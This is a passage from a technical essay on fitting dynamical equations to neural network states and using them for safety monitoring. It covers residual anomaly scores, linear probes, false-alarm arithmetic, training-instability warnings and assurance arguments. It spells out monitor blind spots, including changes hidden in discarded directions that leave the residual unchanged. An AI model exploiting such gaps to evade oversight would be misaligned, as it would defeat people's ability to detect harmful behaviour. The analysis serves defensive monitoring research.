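A third reply is to accept that several descriptions can be correct. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. They also note that some researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict and control the network.

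This seems right for effective equations, since an equation can predict the results of certain interventions without being the only one that does. It is less satisfactory for mechanistic explanations. If two explanations disagree about the result of an untried intervention, researchers should try it. If they agree about every possible intervention, it's hard to see why the choice between them would matter.

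### A short protocol

Before intervening, the researcher should fix the projection and the equation, and write down the predictions. Four tests then cover different ways in which the equation could be wrong:

| Test | Prediction | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Start from new states, with no intervention | The equation forecasts the whole trajectory | The fit holds only near the recorded states |
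| Change the projected coordinates and keep the others | The network follows the equation from the new values | The equation has the wrong terms or coefficients |
| Keep the projected coordinates and change the others | The projected trajectory stays the same | The equation is missing a variable |
| Edit the weights | The trajectory changes as the recalculated coefficients imply | The coefficients do not correspond to those weights |

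Editing a network's weights can reveal an error in an equation that otherwise predicts well. In the rank-one network, the cubic fitted to recordings was dκ/dt = 0.40κ − 0.24κ³, which correctly predicts where the activity settles. A researcher who knows that the leak is −κ might infer that the feedback is 1.40κ − 0.24κ³. If the researcher then multiplies every nᵢ by 0.7, the linear part of the inferred feedback falls to 0.98κ. This is weaker than the leak, so the fitted equation predicts that activity will die out. The true feedback becomes 1.05 tanh κ, which is still just strong enough to sustain activity, and the network settles at κ of about 0.39 or −0.39.

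Each intervention needs a matched control. If the researcher changes a projected coordinate, the control should be an equally large change in another direction that the network normally uses, because a random direction may have no effect. In a residual stream, the equation should also predict the result better than assuming that the displacement persists unchanged. If an intervention replaces the whole state, the researcher should repeat it with the original values of the projected coordinates to measure the effect of the replacement itself.

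Finally, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network of the same design. If the same equation also passes the tests there, it may describe real dynamics, but it doesn't explain anything the network has learned.

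## What such equations could add to safety monitoring

An equation can help people monitor a network even if it doesn't explain how the network works, just as a bank can flag an unusual payment without knowing the reasons for a customer's habits. Signals from inside a network matter more when the model's written reasoning is a poor guide to its behaviour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

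There are three ways to use an equation for monitoring, and they need very different evidence:

| Use | How it would work | Claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Flag steps that the equation predicts badly | Prediction on new data |
| Early warning | Refit the equation during training and watch its coefficients or eigenvalues | Prediction on new data at each checkpoint, and an effective equation if the coefficients are to show what will happen next |
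| Assurance | Argue that the network cannot behave in some way because the equation excludes it | An effective equation that is closed, with a limit on its error and a link from its variables to the behaviour |

None of these strictly requires a mechanistic explanation. Assurance comes close, because the limit on the error would probably have to come from the weights.

### Scoring each step

Let h be the network's full state, h′ its next state, P the projection and f the fitted equation, written as a map from one step to the next. The residual is the gap between the projected next state and the prediction:

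r = Ph′ − f(Ph)

The analyst measures the residual r on ordinary runs that were not used to fit the equation, then sets a threshold that few of them exceed. Suppose there is one coordinate z, the equation is f(z) = 0.9z, and ordinary residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1. The equation predicts a step from 2 to 1.8, so a step from 2 to 2.4 has a residual of 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, or six standard deviations, and triggers an alarm. If 2 and 2.4 are both common values, a monitor that checks one state at a time would detect nothing unusual.

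For this purpose, the 0.9 doesn't need to correspond to anything in the network. A missing variable or a poor library makes ordinary residuals larger, which hides small anomalies, but the score can still pick out large ones.

A large residual only shows that a step is unusual. A harmless question in a language missing from the recordings might produce one. A harmful answer might not, if the network produces it in much the same way as a harmless one.

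The score also has a blind spot. Add a change δ to h and a change δ′ to h′, both confined to directions that P discards, so that Pδ = Pδ′ = 0. For a linear projection such as PCA,

P(h′ + δ′) − f(P(h + δ)) = Ph′ − f(Ph)

Changes confined to the discarded variables, however large, don't immediately alter the residual. They may show up in later residuals if the discarded variables influence the projected ones. But if the equation is exactly closed, the projected coordinates depend only on themselves, so the residual will never reveal these changes, even though closure makes the equation better for forecasting. Tracking the length of the discarded part of the state would help, though it would miss a change in direction that left the length the same.

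A signal can be important in practice without having much variance. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared the internal states of three language models on true answers and on hallucinations, which are fluent but false. The two groups differed on average along a direction that contained less than 3% of the variance. When they removed that direction, their classifier could no longer tell the groups apart. An equation that uses only the first three principal components could easily leave out most of this signal.

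### Comparison with a linear probe

A linear probe is the obvious alternative to a residual score. It multiplies each number in the network's state by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the state if the total is high. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples. Applying a probe takes little compute. The one in *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the states over all the tokens of a response, and applying it takes less than half a millisecond once those states are available.

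Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

The published method most similar to the residual score is Wilson and Akrout's (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*. They turn each token of a response into a vector and fit two linear maps from one token's vector to the next, one on factual responses and one on hallucinated ones. To make the maps more flexible, they add polynomial terms up to degree four. They label a new response a hallucination if the map fit on hallucinated responses predicts it with sufficiently lower total error than the other map.

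The vectors come from a separate embedding model, so this method works on text from any language model but doesn't use the internal states of the model that wrote it. Wilson and Akrout also report some results at whichever threshold gives the best score. A deployed monitor would need a threshold chosen in advance, and might do worse.

*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) applies the same idea to unsafe text and adds a second pair of maps for the prompt. Its best F1 score on the Aegis benchmark was 77.0%, compared with 86.8% for a model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. The method needs examples labelled safe and unsafe, although the paper describes it as needing no task-specific training.

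The score covers the prompt as well as the response because some responses are unsafe only in context. In the paper's example, a customer asks for the tracking history of a missing parcel, and the model grants a $250 refund that nobody requested. But the score can't really test whether a response suits its prompt. With a threshold of zero, it amounts to adding separate scores for the prompt and the response, so if each text counts as safe on its own, the pair does too.

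Other detectors do use internal states. *HD-NDEs* (2025) projects the states of successive tokens with PCA and models their path with a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. The method targets errors in the middle of a sentence, which may barely change the model's state at the last word. For example, that state can be almost the same for "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which end with the same words. On similar pairs of statements about companies, the best of the method's three versions scored 0.738 with Llama-2-7B, while existing classifiers scored 0.540 to 0.564.

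This is reasonable evidence that the whole path can contain information missing from a single state, but it doesn't show that extracting that information requires a differential equation. A linear probe on the average of all the tokens' states, like the one in *Grounding Probes*, would also draw on the middle of the sentence and would be a fairer comparison.

*ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how much attention and the MLP each contribute to the residual stream's updates across layers, and reports better results than earlier detectors. When Lee and colleagues compared it with a linear probe on three datasets of ready-made true and false answers, the linear probe averaged 0.952 and ICR Probe 0.578. They also built 12 more elaborate designs, including some that tracked changes across layers, and none beat the linear probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized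 LLMs* (2026) found that replacing a linear probe with a small neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to ICR Probe, which is designed for text the model generates itself. Linear probes also have trouble with such text. In a small pilot, the direction that separated ready-made true and false answers scored 0.477 on the model's own text, no better than chance. Even among the ready-made answers, the best directions for different datasets were almost at right angles to each other.

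So a linear probe is hard to outperform when its training examples resemble the cases it will be used on. A residual score might have an advantage when they don't, because it needs only ordinary runs and could react to unlabelled kinds of failure. The experiments above don't test this, since the detectors learn from labelled examples of the failure they are meant to detect.

A better test would leave one kind of harm out of the training data, then compare how well the residual score and a probe trained on the other kinds detect it. The test should also include two simpler anomaly scores, the distance of a state from the average state and the size of the change from one state to the next. The second is the residual of the identity baseline, which predicts no change. It may be hard to beat across layers, where the operator in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* reduced that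 baseline's prediction error by only about a fifth.

All of these detectors are research methods, and none uses a sparse governing equation. A short equation would be easier to inspect than a large matrix and would take less compute to run, but a linear probe already takes very little compute.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company's model handles a million calls a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches half the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. That gives five real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.5% of alarms are real.

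For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about five in a million, or 200 times lower. To conclude with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below that, an analyst would need to test it on about 600,000 independent harmless calls, even if it raised no false alarms.

Catching half the harmful calls at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard. If the scores of harmful and harmless calls followed bell curves of equal width, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.986 to do it, and one with an AUROC of 0.952 would catch only about 23%. This is one reason to report how many harmful calls a monitor catches at a stated false-alarm rate, and not just its AUROC.

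Scoring every step makes a false alarm more likely for each response. If a response has 500 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of harmless responses will trigger at least one. To keep the rate at 0.1% per response, the analyst would need to allow only about two false alarms per million steps, or combine the residuals into one score for the whole response.

A residual score could still be useful as a fast first filter. Suppose a slower check examines the 1,005 flagged calls, recognises 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 14 alarms would remain, of which four would be real. This assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same unusual but harmless requests, many more false alarms will remain.

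### Warnings during training

For early warning, the analyst refits the equation as training proceeds. The network's activity changes quickly, while training slowly changes the coefficients of the equation that the activity follows. In the rank-one recurrent network, activity close to zero obeys

dκ/dt ≈ (⟨nm⟩ − 1)κ

The eigenvalue is ⟨nm⟩ − 1, and a small disturbance fades over a time of about 1/(1 − ⟨nm⟩). If training raised ⟨nm⟩ from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, this time would grow from 2 to 10 to 100. Once the eigenvalue passed zero, the network would leave its quiet state. An analyst tracking the eigenvalue could anticipate this change while the network was still quiet. Slower recovery provides the same kind of warning in the finger experiments.

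Some instabilities give no such warning. In the two-weight network with equal weights, K is 4 once the output reaches its target of 2. The differential equation for a small remaining error has an eigenvalue of −4, so it predicts that the error will decay. But training takes finite steps, and each one multiplies the error by about 1 − 4η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.6 that factor is −1.4, so the error changes sign and grows at every step. To detect this instability, the analyst would have to fit the change from one step to the next and watch for a factor approaching −1.

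An abrupt change in the training data or learning rate can push a network into new behaviour without a gradual change beforehand. Coefficients can also drift for harmless reasons. For example, recomputing PCA at every checkpoint may rotate the axes and change every term, so eigenvalues are safer to track than coefficients.

In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used eigenvalues to predict failures before training begins. They passed data through an untrained transformer and, for each layer, fitted a matrix that maps the states entering the layer to the states leaving it. They calculated the share of eigenvalues with magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05. Modes in this range neither grow nor fade much, so Kim and colleagues expected disturbances to persist from layer to layer in networks with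 many of them.

On a memory task, this share predicted which runs would diverge, meaning that the loss or the gradient would exceed a set limit, with an AUROC of 0.995. The best of the baselines based on early training, which counted spikes in the loss over the first 500 steps, scored 0.758. But the results look different when broken down by the type of normalisation, the rescaling that keeps activations within a reasonable range:

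| Normalisation | Runs | Diverged | Share of eigenvalues near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 81 | 0.80 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0 | 0.66 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Three other types | 49 | 0 | 0.13 to 0.16 |

Every run that diverged lacked normalisation. Predicting failure for every network without normalisation would score about 0.989, with no need to compute eigenvalues. The score of 0.995 with eigenvalues is therefore weak evidence that they add any information an engineer didn't already have.

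The eigenvalues are also hard to interpret. In the DeepNorm networks, almost all of them were above 1.05, which would normally indicate growth, yet none of the networks diverged. Kim and colleagues give several possible reasons, including how they rescale the data before fitting. They also note that some networks whose layers are designed to do almost nothing at first have nearly all their eigenvalues close to 1 and usually train well. When they treated the share as a probability of failure, it differed from the observed failure rate by about 28 percentage points on average.

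Their intervention is more convincing. They trained networks without normalisation at high learning rates and added a penalty that discouraged large eigenvalues and pushed the share of eigenvalues near 1 towards a target. The proportion of runs that diverged fell from 66.7% (16 of 24) to 12.5% (3 of 24). Other penalties that needed about as much computation only reduced it to between 45.8% and 54.2%. This suggests that the spectrum, or something closely tied to it, affects stability. The experiment did not test whether a similar method could warn of harmful behaviour, which can develop while the loss falls smoothly.

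Any forecast of training also has to account for how sensitive training is to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same data in the same order, after slightly altering the weights of one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions, as shown by a rise in loss along the straight line between their final weights. The same change had far less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

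An approximate record of a network's starting weights isn't enough to forecast its final weights, but it may be enough to forecast a summary quantity such as performance, which ended up about equal in the paired networks. A warning sign should therefore appear in several runs before anyone relies on it.

The distance between the paired networks didn't grow exponentially, as it would in a linear system with a constant positive eigenvalue. Jiménez-González and colleagues observed exponential separation, but they trained on the full dataset at every step with large, constant learning rates. A single growth rate may describe that kind of training but not more ordinary schedules. Longer training doesn't always make networks more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that, with more pretraining, some language models became more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning.

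### Ruling a behaviour out

An assurance argument would go further than a warning. Suppose a harmful behaviour can occur only when a projected coordinate exceeds 1.5, and under the equation that coordinate never rises above 1. If the equation is accurate enough, the behaviour is impossible.

How accurate it has to be depends on how errors accumulate. Let e(k) be the gap between the network and the forecast after k steps, starting from zero. Let δ be the largest error the equation can make in one step, and L the most by which it can multiply an existing gap. Then

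e(k+1) ≤ L × e(k) + δ

If δ is 0.01 and L is 0.9, the gap can never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so the coordinate stays below 1.1 and the argument succeeds. If L is 1.1, with the same one-step accuracy, the limit on the gap passes 0.5 after 19 steps, so the argument fails in a network with 36 layers.

The argument also fails if the equation isn't closed. In the rank-one network with equal weights, the equation for κ implies that a network starting from κ = 2 can never reach the negative state. But the network did reach that state from very uneven inputs with the same average. An analyst who had tested only equal inputs would have wrongly ruled this out. The intervention tests described earlier could expose such a mistake, but passing them wouldn't rule out other exceptions.

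Finding δ is probably the hardest part. It has to limit the error in every state the network could reach in use, including states produced by people looking for inputs that break the rule. The largest error in a million tests is only a lower bound on the largest possible error, and an average error, like the one *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* reports for its linear operator, does not set an upper limit. An upper limit would have to be derived from the weights and the range of possible inputs.

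The analyst must then connect the coordinate to the behaviour. A small error in the state can still change what a model does. Honarvar's reconstruction of a small language model, for instance, looked accurate but never predicted the same next token as the model. In text generation, each new token becomes part of the next input, so the analyst's argument has to cover everything the model might write and any reply a user might give.

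Derived equations come closest to meeting these demands. Wang and colleagues' 15-variable equation for a ReLU network is exact until a unit switches on or off for a training input. A monitor could check for switches at every training step and alert the analyst at the first one, after which the equation is no longer guaranteed to be exact. But the equation covers only the three training inputs, so it can't rule out any behaviour on other inputs.
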